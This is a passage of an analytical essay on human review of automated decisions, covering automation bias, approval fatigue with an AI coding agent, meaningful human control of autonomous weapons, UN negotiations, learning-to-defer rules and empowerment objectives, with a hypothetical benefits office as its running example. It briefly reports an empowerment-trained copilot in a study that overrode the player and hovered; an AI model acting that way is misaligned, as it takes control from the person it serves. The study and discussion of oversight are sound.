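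Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) found something similar in hiring when they asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job applicants with the help of a simulated AI. Without advice, or with neutral advice, people chose applicants of different races at about the same rate. When the AI was severely biased, they made the choice it favoured in up to 90% of cases. The professionals in the European experiment followed their AI far less often, perhaps partly because the people they were choosing between differed in education, income and age, which gave the professionals other information to use besides the advice.

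The Pakistani trial used GPT-4o, and newer models would presumably make fewer mistakes. That would help patients, but it would not necessarily make doctors better at checking the model's answers. Rarer errors are harder to stay alert for, and when more answers are correct, a reviewer has more chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, can carry out tasks on a computer by itself, but it normally asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests. A high rate is to be expected, since most of the requests are probably harmless. But someone who has approved forty requests in an afternoon may well approve another when the agent asks to delete the wrong folder. Anthropic gave this kind of fatigue as a reason for letting software decide some of the requests.

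In an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, users look less careless. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. That works for a programmer who can see her own project going wrong, but an official supervising a program that decides 10,000 waivers doesn't know the debtors and can't spot mistakes that way.

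### Why checking gets worse

The simplest reason reviewers rely on a machine's recommendation is workload. An office usually buys a program to process more cases with fewer people, which leaves each official less time per case. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that people rely more on a system's advice when they are short of time or the task is complicated. Rejecting a result can also take more work than accepting it. If an official can accept a result with one click but has to write a page to reject it, she will accept more results when the queue is long, including some she doubts.

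Another reason is that officials expect more blame for overriding a program than for following it. If a judge releases someone against the tool's advice and he attacks somebody, a newspaper can write that she ignored a warning. If the tool recommended release, she can say, in von Foerster's terms, "I was told to". Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which judges got recommendations in some bail cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made judges 30% to 40% more likely to be lenient. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even though the predictions of risk stayed the same. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants, but they could expect less blame for a mistake.

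Here the excuse helped defendants by leading to milder decisions, but it can also work against them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, but returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the public scrutiny had put more people in jail for very little benefit.

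People also lose skills that they stop using. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Once a machine takes over the routine work, the person who is supposed to step in when it fails no longer gets any practice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) may have observed this in four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% a few months afterwards.

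Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a decline within months would be alarming. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. The clinics were also doing more examinations. The study gives reason to test for loss of skill, but it does not prove how fast the loss happens. In the benefits office, a loss of skill would be hard to detect unless officials sometimes judged hardship on their own.

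### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and the nearest human operator similarly protects the reputation of the system and of the people who built it.

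Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because a facial-recognition program had wrongly matched him to a suspect. Representatives of all three companies that supplied parts of the system blamed the police for how they used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the program was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that the chief and the companies bear more responsibility than the detective, because they chose to use the program in a mostly Black city even though it was known to do poorly on Black faces.

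That seems right, but it doesn't clear the detective, who could have compared the photograph with the man before arresting him. The crumple zone idea fits better where the reviewer had no real chance to find the error. An official with 90 seconds per file who signs a wrong demand has done what her managers' staffing plan required. If the office disciplines her but keeps the plan, the next official will make the same mistake.

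### Green's critique and the conditions for useful review

Of the 41 policies Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". In his view, all three kinds of policy help bad systems get adopted, because an agency can praise an algorithm as more objective than its staff and then answer critics by saying the staff make the final decision. Austria's employment service did roughly this with a program that assessed jobseekers, calling it precise and objective but also just a "second opinion".

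Green finds a similar contradiction in a ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. In 2016 the court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless unless it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so. The court could defend its judgment by replying that it only had to decide whether the score had harmed this defendant, but that gives other judges little idea of what they should do with a score.

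He also argues that human oversight can't fix a system that would be unjust even if it were accurate. Checking every match carefully would prevent wrongful arrests, but it would do nothing for people who object to the police scanning their faces at all. Better checking might make it harder for them to be heard.

Green's conclusion that people mostly can't oversee algorithms is somewhat too broad, as the Allegheny staff and the best bail judges show. He acknowledges the Allegheny result and doesn't want governments to remove people from decisions. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and would give the algorithm a smaller role the more discretion the decision needs and the less reliable the algorithm is. The agency would test its human oversight in cheap experiments with laypeople before testing it with the officials who will do the job. The public or an elected body would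 then have to approve the plan.

In the benefits office, this would probably let a well-tested program answer the income question, with officials in a limited supervisory role. It would probably also leave waivers to officials unless a trial showed that the program improved their decisions.

Where review has worked, the reviewer usually had information that the program lacked. The Allegheny staff had the correct records and the content of the phone call, and the best bail judges seem to have made good use of facts outside the risk score. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study in which an algorithm's predictions improved radiologists' decisions, on average, only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's background. An official who spends 90 seconds looking at the same data the program used will rarely improve on its recommendation. If she can phone the woman and ask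 about the payslip with somebody else's name on it, she has a good chance of finding a mistake that she couldn't find by studying the score. Some experiments also suggest that people use advice better if they make a provisional decision before seeing it.

The office could test its reviewers by adding files with known errors to their queue, as airports test screeners with images of weapons in luggage. After a few hundred files, it would have rough figures for how many errors officials catch and how many correct results they wrongly change, which it could put into the formula. This would work for the income question. Waivers have no list of right answers, but the office could still check whether an official who approved a refusal had read as far as the second page of the letter, where the debtor mentions that she is about to lose her home.

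## Meaningful human control, from weapons to other systems

Anyone who writes a rule on human review has to decide how much a person must do for her involvement to count. Campaigners and diplomats have argued over this question about weapons since 2013. Their term for the goal, "meaningful human control", has since spread to cars, hiring software and public offices.

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person operating it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone isn't an autonomous weapon if its operator decides what to hit, when and where, and an autonomous weapon doesn't have to contain AI.

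### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. Its *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on British policy, called for a duty in international law to keep "individual attacks" under such control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that others soon dropped the words "individual attacks", so the phrase could also mean control over weapon systems or their critical functions. Controlling a weapon can be very different from controlling each of its attacks. If a commander sends out a weapon for a month and it attacks forty times, she has controlled the weapon in some sense, but she may know nothing about any particular attack.

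In a November memo to diplomats, Article 36 (2013) asked at what point control stops being meaningful. Article 36 (2015) answered in part that meaningful control takes more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". Moyes (2016) set out further requirements in *Key elements of meaningful human control*. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its user must have accurate information about the technology, the intended outcome and the surroundings. People must be able to judge and intervene in time, and somebody must be accountable.

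### Tracking and tracing

Moyes's list is practical, but it doesn't explain why the items on it amount to control. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, looked for an explanation in the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had asked how much control a person needs over an action to be responsible for it. In one of their examples, a learner turns right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have made the car turn right. She couldn't have changed where the car went, but she steered it herself and for her own reasons. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control, and they think it is enough for responsibility.

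Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven turn this idea into two conditions for machines:

- Tracking: the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: people can always trace what the system does back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, and to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

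Tracking depends on how a system would behave if the facts were different. If a fact that ought to matter changes and the system carries on regardless, it isn't tracking that reason.

An officer doesn't meet either condition just by pressing a button whenever a new target appears on his screen. If the program has ignored a reason to hold fire, pressing the button doesn't correct that, and he may have no idea how the program chose the target. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published at the US military academy at West Point, gives the example of Israel's Lavender system, which generated tens of thousands of names of possible targets in the first phase of the Gaza war. Operators often spent only about twenty seconds on each name before authorising a strike, and the system reportedly had an error rate of 10%. At that pace, one person could approve 180 names in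 an hour, about 18 of them wrong. The Israeli military has disputed such accounts, which come largely from anonymous officers. If they are accurate, the operators had very little control over the attacks, even though they approved every one.

A system can also meet both conditions without a person triggering each action. Many warships carry a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles when they are too close for a person to have time to decide. The captain's reason for firing is to stop the missile, and the gun responds to facts relevant to that goal, such as the missile's speed and direction. If the captain understands the gun's limits, switches it on in the right conditions and accepts responsibility for the result, the system also meets the tracing condition.

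The conditions can fail when the surroundings change. The tracking condition is much harder to meet with friendly aircraft overhead than on an empty sea. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile, and its crew shot the jet down, killing both airmen.

### A weapon and a waiver

The Lieber Institute describes a case where the conditions are harder to apply. An operator on an American destroyer in the Red Sea launches a loitering munition, a flying weapon that can circle an area before diving into its target. The weapon uses AI to identify and follow a suspected hostile boat and any boats near it, but the operator must authorise the attack.

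Suppose a fishing boat comes alongside the target, or the target's crew raises a white flag. Either is a strong reason not to attack. If the operator has live video and can still call the weapon off, the weapon and the operator together can respond, even if the weapon's software can't recognise a flag. If the video link fails thirty seconds before impact, they can't respond to anything that happens afterwards.

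Now suppose the navy removes the operator. A commander sends the weapon to patrol a 20-kilometre square of open sea for two hours and to attack only one type of armed boat. She can make up for some of what the software misses by choosing a place and time with no fishing boats. The less she knows about local traffic, the more she is relying on luck rather than control. Her choice of place and time can't easily rule out a surrender, because any enemy crew might surrender.

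Tracing requires the commander to know roughly how often the weapon confuses fishing boats with armed ones. An engineer may know this but believe that the navy will use the weapon only in tests. The commander may accept full responsibility but have heard only that the weapon is "accurate". Neither then satisfies the condition, because the same person must have both the knowledge and the willingness to accept responsibility.

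The same analysis works for the benefits office. Suppose its program predicts who will default, and an official signs each result after 90 seconds. This arrangement fails both conditions, even though a person signs every decision. The program doesn't track hardship, since the woman who keeps up her payments by skipping meals gets a low score. The official could correct this by reading the woman's letter, but doesn't have time. The official also doesn't understand the program, and the data scientist who does has probably never thought of himself as answerable for an eviction.

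A program that waives every debt under $250 may pass both tests without any official seeing a case. The law makes the size of the debt almost the only relevant fact, and the program responds to it every time. Australian law treats such decisions as the Secretary's own. This gives the public someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't ensure that the Secretary, or anyone else who will answer for the program, understands it.

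Waivers for special circumstances are less clear. A language model that reads debtors' letters might respond to more of the relevant reasons than the hurried official does. Nobody could fully explain how it weighs them, but tracing only requires someone to understand what the system can do and its likely effects. A manager who has tested the model on hundreds of files might meet that standard, but only watching a sales demonstration wouldn't be enough.

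So the two conditions don't require a person to decide on waivers. They also don't determine which to grant when a full waiver and a half waiver are on a par, because the program could grant either and still respond to all the relevant reasons. Tracing matters more in such cases, since somebody still has to answer for how the program chooses.

### Versions for engineers

An engineer can't build "responds to the relevant reasons" directly. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that designers can work towards:

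1. The designers define the morally significant situations in which the system may operate. A waiver program might be limited to ordinary debts and switched off after a flood.
2. The people and the system have compatible pictures of the task and of each other. If the program's "high risk" means a high risk of default, the official mustn't read it as a high risk of hardship.
3. People are responsible only to the extent that they have the ability and authority to control the system. An official with 90 seconds per file has the authority but not much ability.
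4. There are explicit links between what the system does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The third property is the most useful addition, because it lets an official object that her managers have made her responsible for something she can't control. Tracing alone doesn't protect her in this way, because managers could satisfy it on paper by training one employee and having her sign a statement accepting responsibility.

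Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the tracking condition to cars that can switch between human and automatic driving, such as a Tesla on Autopilot. They compare it with a standard model from traffic psychology, which separates planning a trip, choosing manoeuvres and operating the controls. A driver has reasons at each of these levels. A car may keep perfectly to its lane, and so respond to her reason for steering, but not to her wish to drive gently for a passenger who has just had surgery.

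Measuring control is much harder than listing its properties. The benefits office could test tracking with invented files, just as it could use them to find a language model's threshold. But to score the test, it would first have to decide which facts should change a decision.

### Objections to the theory

The most common complaint about "meaningful human control" is that the phrase is vague. It is vague in the same way as "special circumstances" in benefits rules, with some of the same advantages. A treaty that set a 20-kilometre limit would be out of date after the next generation of weapons, and states that disagree about details can still sign a general standard. But a benefits claimant can ask a tribunal what "special circumstances" means in her case. States often have no court to settle a dispute about a weapon, so each may keep using its own interpretation.

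A deeper difficulty is whose reasons the system should respond to. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds existing formulations of the account ambiguous, and it is unclear what "relevant moral reasons" are. If they are the reasons the commander actually has, a weapon that reliably carries out her plan to kill civilians is under meaningful human control. If they are the reasons she ought to have, the weapon isn't under meaningful human control, but "control" then partly means doing the right thing, so people have to settle the moral question before they can tell who is in control.

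This problem is just as serious outside war. Robodebt responded very well to the government's wish to recover money and very badly to the reasons in the law. If only the deployer's reasons counted, it would qualify as well controlled. In a public office, it seems better to let the law determine which reasons are relevant, with the legislature able to change them. But that wouldn't have helped the Dutch parents while the courts accepted the harsh reading of the childcare law.

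The theory can also be satisfied when nobody is able to intervene in time. Suppose the waiver program has passed every test, and its manager understands it and accepts responsibility for it. One night the program processes 10,000 files, and the office sends letters to a town where a flood has just destroyed everyone's records. The manager can answer for the letters, but she only finds out about them in the morning, when it is too late to stop them.

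Part of the explanation is that the theory starts from guidance control, which doesn't require the power to change the outcome. The learner in the dual-control car has guidance control without that power. This may be the right standard for judging whether someone deserves blame, but people who want control over weapons usually want to be able to stop them. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven present their conditions as necessary but don't claim that they are sufficient, so they could accept a further requirement. Moyes already includes timely intervention in his list. With the ship's gun, the captain would have to intervene earlier, when deciding whether to switch it on.

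*Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests that accountability becomes clearer if people can show that they met reasonable duties of control when a system fails. Such proof protects operators from unfair blame. But if the operator, the manager and the developer can all show that they met their duties, there may still be a responsibility gap.

### The text from Geneva

States negotiate about autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. A group of government experts held thirty days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 to discuss what an agreement on autonomous weapons might contain.

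The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Most of the measures it listed are ways to achieve what the philosophers call tracking. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. They should also stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement, and make sure that people can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself. The draft also stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and called for training and a responsible chain of command. These provisions come close to tracing, but the draft did not require any one person both to understand a weapon and to answer for it.

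The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then the wording had become "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had strongly recommended putting "human" before both nouns, because "control" alone might include control by software. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but could accept the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

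Negotiators dropped a more substantial provision from the December draft, which had asked states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript from the last week of talks, the chair explains why he removed a paragraph that Austria described as covering manufacturing. He says some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened duties states already have.

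The final text defines these weapons by what they can do, whatever their designers intended. The chair also distinguished between targets chosen by people and targets chosen by the weapon. When the people planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen a specific group of targets. A weapon falls within the definition if they give it only a category, such as tanks, and it selects which ones to attack.

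States read the text differently even before they adopted it. Türkiye declared that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct human control, according to another United Nations transcript. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the text. In the same meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its own form of it, which would leave hardly any state constrained by the requirement.

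### The November conference and the votes in New York

At the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026, states gave the expert group two years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not decide to negotiate a binding treaty. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed one, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

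News reports differ on what this amounts to. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) describes it as the opening of formal negotiations, whereas Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that states failed to agree to launch treaty negotiations. Both descriptions are defensible, because the group must now draft a text, but that text may not be legally binding.

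About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were the main opponents. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of drone warfare than almost any other country, was among those that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). In August, the international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 parties to the convention ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. That is just over half of the 128 parties, and under the consensus rule any one of them could block an agreement.

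The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a treaty to go further than the experts' text. It would ban autonomous weapons that directly target people, and allow others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would avoid many of the problems with tracking. A weapon that attacks only tanks still has to recognise a tank, but it doesn't have to determine whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender.

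No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on weapons don't bind states. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records that in 2023 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against, and China and Israel abstained. That resolution mainly asked for states' views and a report. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution that the Red Cross describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. Support has therefore barely changed, even though the later resolution asks for more.

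In 2025 the Assembly voted by a much narrower margin, 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, to demand that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among those against. The French, British and American governments had said in 2022 that they would keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so their votes don't show that they want to automate those decisions.

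### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy avoids the word "control". A Defense Department directive, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Lieber Institute reports that in March 2026 the American delegation in Geneva rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". An officer who approves a name every twenty seconds may well be acting in good faith, but is hardly taking care over each decision.

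The Americans argue that the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon and where it is used. A system that shoots down drones may need less human input when it fires than a loitering munition over a city. They add that the law of armed conflict already requires people to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm. A fixed standard could also force operators to control everything by hand while an enemy's weapons act faster.

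This is a good argument against requiring a person to approve every strike. It is much weaker against the tracking and tracing conditions, which the ship's gun can meet with nobody at the controls. Those conditions also vary with the surroundings, as the Americans want, but they set a minimum, which the word "appropriate" does not do by itself. The department that uses the weapons largely decides what is appropriate. The Lieber Institute article is fairly sympathetic to the American position, but it warns that without stronger safeguards, such as minimum review procedures, the flexible standard could become a formality in a long war.

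The department's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was partly about who may set such limits. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The department insisted on access for "any lawful use". OpenAI then reached an agreement with the department that referred to existing policy on human control.

The department had a reasonable point about authority, since elected politicians oversee it and nobody elected Anthropic. A government also can't easily plan a defence if each supplier forbids different missions. But a developer may know better than a general how often its model mistakes one thing for another. Tracing also applies to the developer, as part of the chain of design and operation, so it has a reason to refuse uses it isn't prepared to answer for.

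The department can rewrite its own directive, but it would need Anthropic's consent to change a restriction in their contract. That restriction covers only Anthropic's models, though, and the company might never learn about a breach on a classified mission.

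## How a system can be built to leave decisions with people

Contracts and laws can restrict what a system decides, but engineers still have to build a system that complies. They can program it to pass some cases to a person, or give it an objective that rewards it for keeping people's options open. A system that does both still applies rules that somebody chose, so the office that runs it also needs ways to reconsider those rules.

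### Passing a case to a person

Deferral means that a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published the basic rule for deferral in 1957 and 1970, as *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) recounts. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a smaller amount, *c*, for declining to answer. The machine should answer only when its confidence is above 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, the value used in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the machine has to be more than 80% sure. A machine that is 75% sure should decline, because answering would carry an expected penalty of 0.25.

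Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty for declining a case, no matter who then handles it. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) compares the machine with the person who would take over. The machine should defer when its expected error exceeds the person's expected error plus a penalty for asking them.

Suppose the program has a 12% chance of getting the woman's income wrong and an official has an 8% chance. The office treats the official's time as equivalent to 3 percentage points of error. Passing the file to the official therefore counts as 8 + 3 = 11 points, which is less than 12, so the program should pass it on. If the program's chance of error were 10%, it would keep the file, although the official would still be more accurate.

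Somebody has to choose the 3 points, and so decide how many wrong debts an hour of an official's time is worth. If the figure were 5, the total for deferring would be 13 points and the program would keep the case. A manager who wanted fewer staff could raise the figure without changing the rest of the program.

To estimate both error rates, the program needs old cases for which the office has the correct answer as well as the official's. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" as one more possible output. The formula in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows that training rewards this output only when the official was right. Mozannar and Sontag also show why engineers should train answering and deferring together. A simple program trained to handle both employees and shopkeepers may do badly on both. If officials are excellent with shopkeepers, the program should specialise in employees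 and pass shopkeepers' cases to the officials.

The method was tested on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays, with simulated experts for the X-rays. The results are some evidence that it works where a correct answer exists, but they don't show how tired officials with a long queue would handle the files they get. If the program takes most of the routine work, officials might also lose practice, and their error rate might rise from 8% to 10%. The penalty for deferring would then be 13, so the program would keep more files and officials would get even less practice.

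Referring only low-confidence cases to officials also misses some that a person should see. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where similar cases have had different answers, from novelty, where the training data contained few or no similar cases. After a flood, a program could give a wrong answer with high confidence about a debtor whose income stopped overnight. The office therefore needs a separate check on how closely a file resembles those used in training. It also has to decide how strict to make the confidence threshold, because a stricter one sends officials more files (*Classification with Reject Option*, 2025).

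### Why confidence is the wrong test for a waiver

The office has no list of correct answers to the waiver question, only records of what officials decided, so an "error" is a disagreement with the record. Suppose that in files like the woman's, officials waived half the debt in 70% of cases and all of it in 30%. A program that always recommends waiving half will disagree with the record in 30% of these cases.

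A second official who chooses as her colleagues do will differ from the record more often than the program does. One official chooses half and the other all in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cases, while the program differs from the record in 30%. The program therefore keeps the file even if there is no penalty for asking her. More generally, if *p* is the share of officials who made the more common choice, the program differs from the record in 1 − *p* of cases and the official in 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at least as large because *p* is at least one half. She can match the record more often than the program only if she has information about the case that the program lacks.

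Mozannar and Sontag's method is reasonable where each case has a true answer, as their formulas assume. But an office that applied it to waivers would count an official's independent judgement as a mistake.

Chow's rule would refer some of these files to a person, since the program is only 70% sure. It would fail where officials had all made the same decision. A program trained on the Dutch tax authority's childcare-benefit decisions, for example, could have been almost certain that the next parent should repay everything, so the rule would not have referred the case. The ensemble of weightings that flags hard choices would catch some cases that a single prediction misses, but only within the range of weightings that somebody has already set.

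So the office has to decide in advance which kinds of question to reserve for people, however high the program's confidence score. The legislature or the head of the department could write the list. It might include every request for a hardship waiver and every objection that a rule shouldn't apply to the person. The program needs a simple way to identify these cases, such as a box on the form that any debtor can tick. A language model could also look for them in letters, provided doubtful letters go to an official.

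Having officials read the files takes relatively little time. If 400 of the office's 10,000 debtors ask for a waiver and each file takes half an hour, the work takes 200 hours, or about 27 working days for one official. The office should pause collection during the review and hide the program's recommendation until the official reading the file has made a provisional decision.

### Rewarding a system for keeping options open

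A system can also affect people's choices without deciding anything about them, for example by changing what they can do next. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this called empowerment. It is the maximum information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world:

empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

Here S is the later state, A is the person's action, and H measures uncertainty in bits. The expression in brackets is how much knowing the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose her actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can reach.

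Suppose the office's website has four buttons that let a debtor pay in full, ask for instalments, request a waiver or appeal, and each button starts a different procedure. She has four possible results, or 2 bits of empowerment. If a redesign removes the waiver and appeal buttons, she has two results, or 1 bit. If all four buttons remain but the office ignores which one she presses, she has 0 bits. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that opens doors for a person. Opening a second door to the same room adds nothing to the person's empowerment, and neither does opening a door that is too small for them.

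A system that maximises empowerment doesn't have to guess what a person wants. Du and colleagues simulated a person in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side, and a robot that could move the blocks. When the robot tried to infer her goal from her movements and treated every square as a possible goal, she reached it in 50% of trials. Sometimes the robot put a block on her goal. When the robot maximised her empowerment, she always reached her goal, though it took her longer. But inferring the goal worked just as reliably, and faster, when the robot had only two possible goals to choose from and one of them was right.

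The researchers then had 20 people play a game of landing a spacecraft with a software copilot. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one trained partly on a rough substitute for empowerment, mainly because the second copilot kept the craft steady. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and just hovered, because a hovering craft can still go almost anywhere. An official faces the same problem, because a system designed only to keep options open would have an incentive never to let her sign the waiver.

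In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a programming assistant. They used a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of code was, and trained the assistant to complete only the predictable part and leave the rest to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to an untrained assistant that made longer suggestions. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, so the results are weak evidence about other work.

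This method has the same weakness as deferral by confidence. If the office refuses a waiver in nine out of ten letters, the refusal is predictable, and an assistant trained this way might write it before the official has thought about the case. Programmers may not mind an assistant filling in a routine line of code, but in a letter such a line can contain the whole decision.

People may also feel less in control than a measure of their options suggests. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people used a robot arm to grasp objects. The more the robot did by itself, the less they felt they were the ones acting.

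### Trivial options and long menus

Counting options looks crude, but it follows from assumptions that look harmless. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu considered how to rank menus by the freedom of choice they offer. They proposed three conditions:

1. All menus with a single option offer equal freedom.
2. A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
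3. If someone adds the same new option to two menus, their ranking doesn't change.

They proved that the only transitive ranking that meets all three conditions ranks menus by their number of options. The proof for two-option menus starts with any four options, a, b, c and d. By the first condition, {a} equals {c}. By the third, adding b to both keeps them equal, so {a, b} equals {b, c}. In the same way, {b} equals {d}, and adding c to both makes {b, c} equal to {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} equals {c, d}.

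This result is best read as a reason to doubt the third condition. A menu with only a full waiver and a menu with only a plan to repay $51 a week offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice. If we add a plan to repay $50 a week to both, then according to the theorem, the woman has no more freedom choosing between a waiver and the $50 plan than between the $50 and $51 plans. Pattanaik and Xu themselves gave a similar example, with a train and two cars of different colours. Amartya Sen objected that counting also ignores how good the options are, so three terrible ones would offer as much freedom as three good ones.

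Empowerment has the same problem, because two repayment plans that differ by a dollar lead to different states. A designer could treat those states as one, but she would then be deciding which differences matter to debtors, which is the kind of guess empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, have a better answer to the objection that more options can be a burden. For each goal that a person might have, they estimate the probability *V* that she would achieve it if she tried. With the setting they used in their experiment, her power is:

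power = log<sub>2</sub> (sum of *V*² over all her possible goals)

If she can reach any of four goals with certainty, the sum is 4 and she has 2 bits, as before. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different results in all, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and she has 0 bits. The measure therefore rewards a system for making results reliable.

Heitzig and Potham's model also allows for mistakes, which people make more often with long menus. In the model, the best number of options is about *e*<sup>β</sup> − 1, where β describes how reliably a person picks the option they want. The table uses an invented value of 2 for β, which gives a best menu of about six options.

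| Repayment plans offered | Chance that she picks the plan she wants | Power (bits) | Power if she never made mistakes (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 40 | 16% | 0.02 | 5.32 |

By this measure, an office that offered her forty repayment plans would have given her almost no power. An adviser who helped her choose could do more for her than another plan would, because better choices raise *V*.

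Trivial options still count, however. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) explicitly requires that the measure not distinguish between goals, so a debtor's ability to avoid eviction counts no more than her ability to get her letters on blue paper. The reason given is that a system that doesn't rely on knowing people's actual goals can't act on a wrong guess about them. That is a good reason for caution in a general-purpose robot. A benefits office has less need for a neutral system, because hardship already matters more under the law than the color of a letter.

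### Other people's options

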